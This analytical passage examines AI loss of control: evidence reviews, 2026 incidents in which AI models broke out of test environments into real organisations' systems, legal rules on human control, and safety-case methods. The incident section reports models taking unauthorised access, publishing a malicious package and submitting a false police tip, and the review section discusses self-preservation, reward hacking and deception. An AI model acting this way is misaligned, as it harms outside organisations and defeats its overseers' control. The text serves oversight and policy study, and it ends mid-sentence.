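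The match is imperfect because the grades measure harm. Stix and colleagues start from two dimensions, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But they use the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph has no place for an event that is severe but brief, or mild but unstoppable. A trading agent that lost $5 billion in one transaction and then stopped on command would lie above their line, although its owner never lost general control. An agent that nobody could stop but that cost its owner only $1,000 a year would lie far below it.

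They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and their boundaries are approximate. They also warn that loss of control may develop so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. The low-cost but unstoppable agent would be such a sign. A separate scale for persistence, such as how long people take to regain the power to stop the system, would distinguish it from the egg example.

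### The October 2026 review

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether AI systems could cause a loss of control. They define loss of control as developers being unable to reliably predict or steer a system, which could cover fairly small failures. But the evidence they examined is about agents that might seek power and resist correction, so their findings bear mostly on general control. They left out cases in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI.

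From published accounts of how such an agent might escape control, they drew eight properties:

- agency
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralisation
- persuasion
- reward hacking
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances
- strategic deception

They then assessed 19 studies, some of which covered several properties. Three of the reviewers independently rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered and whether the results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study was inadequate in any of these respects, they called its evidence "speculative". If the study mostly warranted caution, they judged the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the findings. Only a study that was sound in most respects could support a "highly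 plausible" or "highly implausible" judgment.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the only two studies had opposite results, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. No study received the top rating for whether its results would hold in real use.

The evidence from individual studies is hard to interpret. In one study, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where a harmful act was the only way to keep pursuing their goal. The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have been solving the problem they were given. In another, models that had learned to exploit easy flaws in their training tasks later rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in under 1% of trials, but further training didn't eliminate it.

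The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Uuk and colleagues worked out that a stricter rater would have judged five more properties speculative. A more lenient rater would have judged agency and strategic deception highly plausible, and situational awareness plausible instead of implausible. The original rating of implausible for situational awareness also fits poorly with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues suspect that some models had merely memorised the tests.

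"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight properties into an overall figure, since nobody knows how they would interact. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. Realistic evidence may never be available for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to test whether it could survive there.

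The review's greatest weakness is that it covers only models released up to mid-2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced. It therefore leaves out the events of 2026, when models reached real systems outside any experiment designed to test whether they would.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. By the following day, it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

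The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious incident. In four runs of the same exercise, it obtained credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Mythos 5 had considered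 early on that it might be on the real internet, but decided it wasn't, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. The third model, a research prototype, broke into one company's application, concluded that its target was real and stopped of its own accord.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider scan of 481 million records found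 nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had similar trouble with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice then. It published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer tests models this way.

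Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of the categories it lists, Claude worked around a restriction or exploited a flaw. In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police form to claim that it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

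The form's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached a detective (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

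### Losing control and never having had it

All these incidents were failures of operation-level control, but only the OpenAI case was clearly a *loss* of it. OpenAI had put a barrier around its models, and they got through it. Anthropic thought a barrier separated its cybersecurity tests from the internet, but there was none, so it never had the control it believed it had. The UK institute had left the internet open on purpose.

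In the case of the police tip, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. No person or rule determined whether the model would send that form. A stronger barrier would help in OpenAI's case, and checking that the barrier existed would have helped in Anthropic's tests, but in the police tip case the missing safeguard was a rule on submitting forms.

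None of these incidents is a loss of general control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, since neither company has reported a model that it could no longer stop. They are almost certainly deviations on the three-grade scheme. The known damage is far below $1.4 billion.

### Two readings of the same events

Arguably, the developer kept control, because it found the problem and corrected it. Anthropic leans towards this view of its July cases. It describes them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and points out that no model copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. Once Anthropic knew what had happened, it halted the tests, changed how it ran them and added monitoring. A company that had lost general control of its models could not have done all of this.

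One argument that control was lost is that there is no sign Anthropic interrupted any of these acts while it was happening. Anthropic found the four break-ins involving its models by searching old records. The registry removed the malicious package, a spam filter caught the false tip, and the prototype stopped itself. Anthropic learned of the January incident about seven months after it happened, and might not have searched without OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic could have switched Opus 4.7 off, but that did not help the company whose data the model reached.

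The first reading also relies on a biased sample, because the list leaves out incidents that nobody found. We know about the listed incidents mostly because the developers found them, so it is not surprising that the developers then corrected them.

Anthropic's response shows that it had general control of its testing programme, but not that it had general control of each model during the run that went wrong, because nobody tried to stop one. Anthropic probably could have, since the models were running on its own dedicated infrastructure and none is known to have resisted. Still, "control held" is too generous a description of acts that other people's security systems had to stop, and "control was lost" is misleading if it suggests that nobody could get it back.

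### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test would be to interrupt a model partway through an intrusion in a sealed copy of a real network. If staff could halt it within a minute, general control was probably intact in July and the failure was in detecting the intrusion. If the model delayed the shutdown or carried on somewhere else, the problem would be much worse than the published accounts suggest.

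The test should also measure harm that continues after the model has stopped. Stix and colleagues divide persistence into how hard it is to prevent further harmful acts by the system and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. Stopping Mythos 5 just after it published its package would have prevented the break-in that followed, but the package would have stayed online and other systems would have kept installing it. Being able to stop a model therefore gives a developer only partial control if it can't withdraw what the model has released or cancel the credentials it has taken.

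It is also unclear how many incidents the developers missed. Anthropic's wider scan found all four known break-ins again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A scan that found only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, so they weren't much of a test. An outside group could learn more by hiding realistic intrusions among the records and counting how many the scan found. METR's review, for which Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts, could help with this.

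Finally, a correction has to work. Anthropic's new classifier, which is supposed to block escape attempts before they run, could give the company operation-level control over such attempts if it catches most of the ones that testers plant. In a later search of recent internal tests, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside systems that were off limits. It did find several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in. The fault behind the July incidents was therefore not unique, and a developer that keeps finding misconfigurations after its models have used them can't yet claim to control which systems those models access.

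## What laws, treaties and company rules require

Anyone who writes a rule requiring human control of AI must decide whose control it protects, what that control covers and how to prove that someone has it. Diplomats have argued about these questions longest for weapons that select their own targets. They still disagree about whether people must control each attack or only exercise judgement over the weapon's use.

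### Autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a list of elements for a possible new instrument. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, without intervention by its operator, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that this description could cover a network in which the sensors and programs that find, check and strike the target change from one attack to the next. A commander might then not know beforehand exactly which equipment makes up the weapon.

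The chair explained where the boundary lies on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon falls within the description if the people planning the attack choose only a category of target and the system decides which objects in it to attack, but not if the planners pick the targets themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone sent to attack any warship of a certain type would therefore count, but a drone sent after one identified group of warships would not. This is roughly the boundary of operation-level control over the choice of target. Delegates also discussed whether people must determine the moment of the attack. One delegate objected, according to another United Nations transcript, that a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgement. That seems right if the strike comes seconds later, but less so if the crew has an hour in which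 to surrender.

The draft that the experts were revising also had a paragraph on human control, which Human Rights Watch, a campaigner for a treaty on these weapons, urged states to keep. According to its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the paragraph called for a chain of command able to assess whether a use is lawful, and for limits on targets, area, duration and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and people had to be able to deactivate it. The limits rule out some attacks in advance, and the power to deactivate the weapon is part of general control, so the draft included elements of both operation-level and general control.

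Delegates disagreed about whether these measures were obligations. Israel regarded them as practical tools that states may use where appropriate, and Canada did not think a state had to meet them all. Pakistan replied that states could not choose which ones to follow. If Israel is right, a state could comply with the text even if nobody could deactivate its weapon.

Delegates spent much of the session debating whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Israel wanted "control" first because "human judgement and control" might suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean a machine controlling itself.

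Norway and Pakistan made the best case for control during an attack. Norway's delegate argued that the laws of war require constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change, and must be able to apply their new judgement to the weapon. Pakistan's delegate added that care, a standard of conduct, differs from capacity, the ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would have met the requirement "whatever the system was capable of doing". By the same reasoning, a company that chose its AI agent carefully would have met the requirement even if it could not stop the agent.

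Another reason, Panama's delegate said, is that human control helps establish who is legally responsible for a war crime. A state is responsible for its army's strikes either way, but a criminal court has to find a person who did something wrong.

The best argument on the other side came from Singapore, which said that an air-defence system may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, so nobody could meaningfully intervene while it works. Israel's delegate added that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its limits, the mission plan and the decision to switch it on, without supervising it throughout. The United States has long argued, including in its *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), that autonomy can also help armed forces obey the law. If an autonomous weapon aims more accurately than a frightened soldier, requiring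 a person to approve each shot could lead to more civilian deaths.

Singapore's example is convincing, but it doesn't count against Norway's proposed wording, which expressly ruled out a need for constant direct control. Under that wording, people would only have to be able to act on a judgement when the law requires one. The law can hardly require a new judgement in the last three seconds before a missile hits a ship, but it could more plausibly require one while a drone searches a town for six hours. The two sides are closer than their wording suggests, as Pakistan's delegate also noted, and much of the remaining disagreement is about long missions.

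The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a position between them. Its delegate said the laws of war require people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This resembles operation-level control applied to each attack, although one attack may include several engagements. Norway also wanted to limit the number of engagements, so that a person would have to reauthorise the weapon before it continued.

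The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes making control easier by restricting what autonomous weapons may attack. The ICRC wants to ban those that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon. This restriction is especially sensible for a weapon that nobody can recall. The draft contained neither restriction. The ICRC also wants states to test these weapons in realistic and varied conditions, because a commander who can't predict a weapon's effects can't control them.

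### What the Pentagon requires

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input.

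The evidence comes from tests in realistic conditions, including tests against an enemy who adapts, and from reviews by senior officials before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from the reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

Testing can measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target. In this respect, it is better evidence than a person's approval of every strike, since Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that an operator's approvals show very little when they are given every few seconds. But tests cover only the conditions their designers included, and the officials who judge the results work for the department that wants the weapon.

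Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, also doesn't regard cursory human approval as control. Its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported counting a weapon as autonomous if people gave it only "nominal human input" after activation, as a draft from that year did. The group's more basic objection is that the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a general profile of targets and may not know which target the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The commander has then approved the attack based on a description that leaves out much of what a careful person would want to know.

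In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for a ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft only called on states to preserve control and did not prohibit weapons that make it impossible. The talks then moved further from what Human Rights Watch had requested. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed a paragraph in the final week because some delegations thought its "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

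None of this is binding yet. Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that it sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. More than 70 states supported the elements as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), but at the treaty's review conference in November, governments could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. ThePrint reported in March that both countries had argued that existing law is enough.

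### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains the most detailed civilian rule on human oversight, though it doesn't apply to purely military systems. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a power grid. The provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively in use. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

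Article 14 draws on both notions of control, since overriding an output concerns a single decision and the stop button concerns the whole system. It doesn't fully secure either. If a recruiter can overturn any rejection the software proposes but looks at only one in fifty, the software in effect decides the other forty-nine, even though the recruiter has the power that Article 14 requires. As for general control, a stop button lets the employer halt the software but not correct it, and the employer would usually have to ask the provider for a correction.

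The EU AI Act requires a human decision in every case for only one type of system: software that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

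Article 14 is also better suited to systems that give advice than to agents that act. A bank clerk can ignore a faulty credit score, but it may be too late to override an AI agent that has already emailed the rejection or deleted the file.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since developers who know about agents' failures don't seem to check the agents' actions more closely. It would be better to test overseers by planting wrong outputs and counting how many they overturn, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require this. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers assess and document their own compliance. The company with the supplier agent probably wouldn't have to prove anything under Article 14, because paying invoices isn't on the list.

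Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. EU lawmakers have amended the law to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### The Commission and the escaped agents

The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and can act against their developers before Article 14 applies. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations, possibly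 before the end of the month, of Anthropic and OpenAI over the tests in which their agents broke into other systems.

Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic could say it intended a simulation and didn't know its models could reach the internet.

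If that defence worked, a developer would improve its legal position by failing to check whether its test environment was sealed, which would be a strange result for a safety law. The defence also wouldn't help a developer that tested a model already on the market.

If the Act does apply, much could depend on what "control" means. The Commission could use the Code of Practice's definition to argue that the companies failed to direct their models reliably. The companies could answer that they were always able to shut the models down, and both claims could be true.

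### California's list of incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. One of the catastrophic risks it covers is a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law doesn't define control or evasion, but it treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

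The phrase "developer or user" is ambiguous about whether a model must evade the control of both parties or only one. A stolen model that obeys the thieves has escaped its developer but not its users, so it has evaded control only if escaping one party is enough.

Developers must report four types of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
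- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

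The known break-ins by Anthropic's models probably fall outside all four types. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and Anthropic's accounts don't describe a model deceiving the company to get around its monitoring. A narrow list is reasonable, since an office that received a report of every misdirected command might overlook the serious ones. But this list excludes a model that breaks into a real company's database and happens to do little damage, and a regulator could learn from that kind of near miss. The deadline also depends on the developer's monitoring. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so even if the law had covered the incident, no report would have been due for about seven months.

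SB 53 gives the state some earlier information. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These documents can reveal what a developer believes about its control over its models, but they don't show that anyone has tested that control.

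### Promises made in late 2026

In November 2026, Burnham called for humans always to keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said one reason was that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. This reason concerns control over the development of AI. A company might approve every action its current model takes for customers and still have little say over what the next model is like, if AI systems do most of the design work.

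Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could provide evidence of whether a general promise of human oversight is being kept. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. For some time, therefore, that evidence may depend on what companies are willing to disclose.

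The American commitments have earlier deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*.)

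In business, "internal controls" usually means the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies. An auditor could find that a company held every safety meeting and signed every form, and still not know whether anyone could stop its strongest model. The standards could avoid this by requiring auditors to watch a shutdown or plant a dangerous command. If they only require paperwork, the audits will show that managers control the company, but not whether anyone can control the AI.

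An auditor hired by the company also has a reason to please the client. An outside audit is still better than relying on a developer's own claims, particularly if the auditors can choose what to test and publish what they find.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown, which supports general control. Models must also fail a task rather than work around a rule, which supports operation-level control wherever a rule determines what the model may do.

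A model that reliably followed the second duty would have stopped in most of the milder incidents that Anthropic reported in October. But such a model could still do harm that no rule mentions. It might, for example, still have sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, because nobody had forbidden it to submit forms.

Failing a task can also cause harm. If the supplier agent meets an unexpected restriction halfway through moving the company's accounts to a new system, stopping could leave both sets of records incomplete. Stopping is usually better than letting the agent decide which restrictions matter, but the company should make sure in advance that staff can finish or reverse the work.

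The larger weakness is that the model itself has to carry out the code, and a misaligned model may ignore it. A proposal from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, depends less on the model's cooperation. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he argues that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The code and the outside stop mechanism would work well together, since either might succeed when the other failed.

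So far, the code shows only what Microsoft wants. At publication, the company had not used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft would then have to test whether its models accept shutdown in the middle of a task they could otherwise finish, regardless of how a person words the command.

### The developer's control and the public's

These rules differ in whose control they protect and in who judges the evidence.

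| Rule | Who is meant to have control | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Senior defence officials |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system for the organisation that uses it | Mostly the provider, with regulators able to check |
| SB 53 | The developer or user | The developer, which reports to the state |
| White House accord | The company | Auditors hired by the company |
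| Microsoft's draft code | People with authority over the model | Microsoft, unless it invites others |

The civilian rules mostly place control with people who work for a company. This makes sense if the danger is that an AI system does something nobody wanted, but it offers much less protection if the company wants something the public would refuse. If a developer ordered its model to break into a rival's network, and the model obeyed and would stop if told to, the order would be a crime, but the model would not have evaded its developer's control under SB 53. A stronger off switch would not help the rival either, because only the people who gave the order could use it.

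Pettit's argument about the benevolent despot applies to a company that has complete control of a very powerful model. Even if the company uses the model kindly, the public still depends on its goodwill. For the public to have general control, the state must be able to find out what the model is doing, change the terms on which the company uses it and make the company stop. Of these rules, the Commission's power to keep a model off the EU market comes closest to providing that control, but it is less useful against a model that a developer uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to tell California about the risks of internal use, but the state can't order a developer to stop merely because it objects to the risks reported.

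The public's control of an AI system still depends on the developer's control of it. If a government orders a company to withdraw a model, the company's engineers will usually have to carry out the order. If they can no longer stop the model, the order will fail, however clear the law is.

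## Which kind of control a safety case establishes

A regulator who requires a company to keep its AI under control has to judge whether the company has done so, mostly from evidence the company provides. The company can present this evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) notes that six British industries already use safety cases. But a company making a safety case normally argues that its system is unlikely to do serious harm, and it can sometimes do this without showing that anybody controls the system.

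### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent pays only genuine suppliers". Evidence, such as test results and logs, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company sends its agent 500 forged invoices and the agent pays none of them. The argument then has to explain why those forgeries resemble the ones a real fraudster would send. Otherwise the test shows only that the agent can recognise the company's own forgeries.

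A safety case also states the context in which its claims hold. The company might claim that its agent is safe for paying existing suppliers from one account. If the company later lets the agent add suppliers, it needs new evidence. It may need new evidence even if it changes nothing itself, because the developer can update the underlying model without notice.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims in them into three types. In an assertion-based claim, the developer states outright that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, or at least as safe as an earlier version. In a constrained claim, the developer states that the system is safe within certain limits, for example when only authorised staff use it. In a capability-limited claim, the developer states that the system is safe because it lacks a particular capability.

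Capability-limited claims are the closest to operation-level control, but their wording can mislead. If software prevents an agent from connecting to outside databases, the company has operation-level control over those connections. Lee and colleagues also give the example "System X cannot initiate tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction". They class this as a property of the model itself, although it sounds like operation-level control. A reader can't tell from the sentence whether anything would stop the model if it did start a task. Lee and colleagues would class the same limit differently if a filter outside the model enforced it, so the reader has to find out what enforces it.

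A constrained claim can involve general control if the system must halt or hand over to a person when it leaves its tested limits. Such a claim requires evidence from after deployment, but at most about a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions made once the system was in use.

### What the top claim is about

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%, while the system is in use before the next assessment. The developer first describes the whole system, including the people who run it, and lists the outcomes it must avoid. The developer then justifies any assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together.

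Control may appear lower in the safety case, as a reason to think that one of those outcomes is unlikely, but it doesn't have to appear at all. A system that nobody can stop could satisfy the top claim if it were too weak to do much damage. Even perfect control wouldn't be enough to establish the claim, because Clymer and colleagues count human misuse as a cause of catastrophe, and the controller might want to use the system for an attack.

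They describe four kinds of argument that developers can use, separately or together.

An *inability* argument is meant to show that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team lists ways the system or its users might cause one. It then designs simpler tasks that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those plans, and checks that the system fails them even after being trained on them. If the argument succeeds, the system is safe without any control, including a working off switch.

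An inability argument might show that the supplier agent could not bring down the banking system, but it could not show that the agent won't pay a forged invoice, since the company bought it to pay invoices. Developers of the strongest models can no longer make some of these arguments. After models broke into several real organisations' systems in 2026, their developers can hardly argue that those models are unable to break into computers.

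In a *control* argument, the claim is that existing measures prevent the system from causing a catastrophe, even if it might be able to cause one without them. Clymer and colleagues cautiously assume that some models and users will follow the best plan they have for causing harm. A red team then has to show that no such plan would get past the measures. This establishes a limit on outcomes, whatever the model's goals, but it doesn't establish that anyone can direct the system. The measures might block dangerous operations, let staff shut the system down in time, or do both, so the term "control argument" doesn't specify which notion of control the evidence supports.

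In a *trustworthiness* argument, developers accept that the system could cause a catastrophe but argue that it won't, because it reliably behaves as they intended. Whether this supports a claim about control depends on which behaviour they demonstrate. Showing that a model accepts correction and shutdown establishes that it is corrigible, which is part of the case for general control. If developers show only that it is truthful and considerate, we still don't know what anyone could do if its character changed.

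Rare failures are hard to rule out in this way. Suppose one input in a million makes a model behave disastrously. A developer that tests 100,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of finding such an input, but if users then send ten million, we should expect about ten disasters. Clymer and colleagues also consider a model that behaves well while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. They think ruling out this possibility will probably take fundamental advances in research.

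In a *deference* argument, the developer shows that AI advisers are trustworthy and judge safety at least as well as human decision-makers, then accepts their judgement that another system is safe. People may still sign the approval, but they have handed over part of general control, because setting a system's limits involves judging what is safe. If they can't follow the advisers' reasoning, they can only guess when to overrule it.

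Anthropic tried something milder in August 2026. According to The Next Web, it gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the company's risk report left out or misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes, the model called the assessment largely faithful but judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair but published the report anyway. The company was taking advice from the model rather than deferring to it, since it made the decision itself. Mythos 5 was also one of the models under assessment, so its praise is weak evidence. Its criticisms are stronger evidence, because a model trying to protect itself would have had little reason to make them.

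### Mapping who controls what

A developer can look for places where control could fail by using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers have used widely in aviation, car making and defence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory behind it, which treats safety as a problem of control. A system becomes unsafe when its controllers no longer keep it within its safety limits, and this can happen even if every part works as intended.

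In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) describes the method in four stages. The analyst first identifies the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then maps the controllers, which can be people, teams, programs or AI agents, along with the actions each one uses to affect something else and the feedback it receives. The third stage is to work out how each action could be unsafe, and the fourth is to work out what could cause that.

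Mylius points out that "control" here covers almost any command or constraint. An arrow on the map therefore shows who has the job of controlling something, not that they succeed. The map does separate operation-level control from general control, however. An arrow from a clerk to a single payment represents the former, while an arrow from the finance director to the agent's instructions represents part of the latter. The analyst has to consider how each could fail.

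Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One hazard they found was that the safety team might shut down the agent only after it had produced something harmful. The warning might reach the team late, or the team might recognise the problem at once but have to wait for authorisation under the company's procedures. In both cases the off switch works, but general control fails because nobody uses the switch in time.

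A related method, which looks at how ordinary work wears safeguards down, revealed a failure of operation-level control. A reviewer usually sees the agent's explanation together with its code, so even a careful reviewer may check only whether the code matches the explanation, not whether the code is a good idea. Safeguards can also weaken together. Staff add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and leave the review process unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but all of them reduce the company's margin for error.

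Carlucci and colleagues also compared the safety frameworks and other documents that AI developers publish. They found someone named as having the authority to expand a model's deployment before an audit was complete, but no one named as having the authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person internally, but until they name one, outsiders lack an important piece of evidence for general control.

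Two analysts using STPA could draw different maps of the same company, and a list of possible failures doesn't tell us how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occurs at a real developer. Still, STPA can be useful with modest effort. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. They thought that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

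### One branch for the supplier agent

Suppose the supplier company requires approval for payments above $10,000 and wants to show that the remaining payments are safe. One claim in its safety case might be that, if the agent starts accepting forged invoices, unapproved payments will cost the company no more than $50,000 before somebody stops them. The control action is the finance director's suspension of the agent's access to the bank. Using Mylius's categories, this action could be unsafe in four ways:

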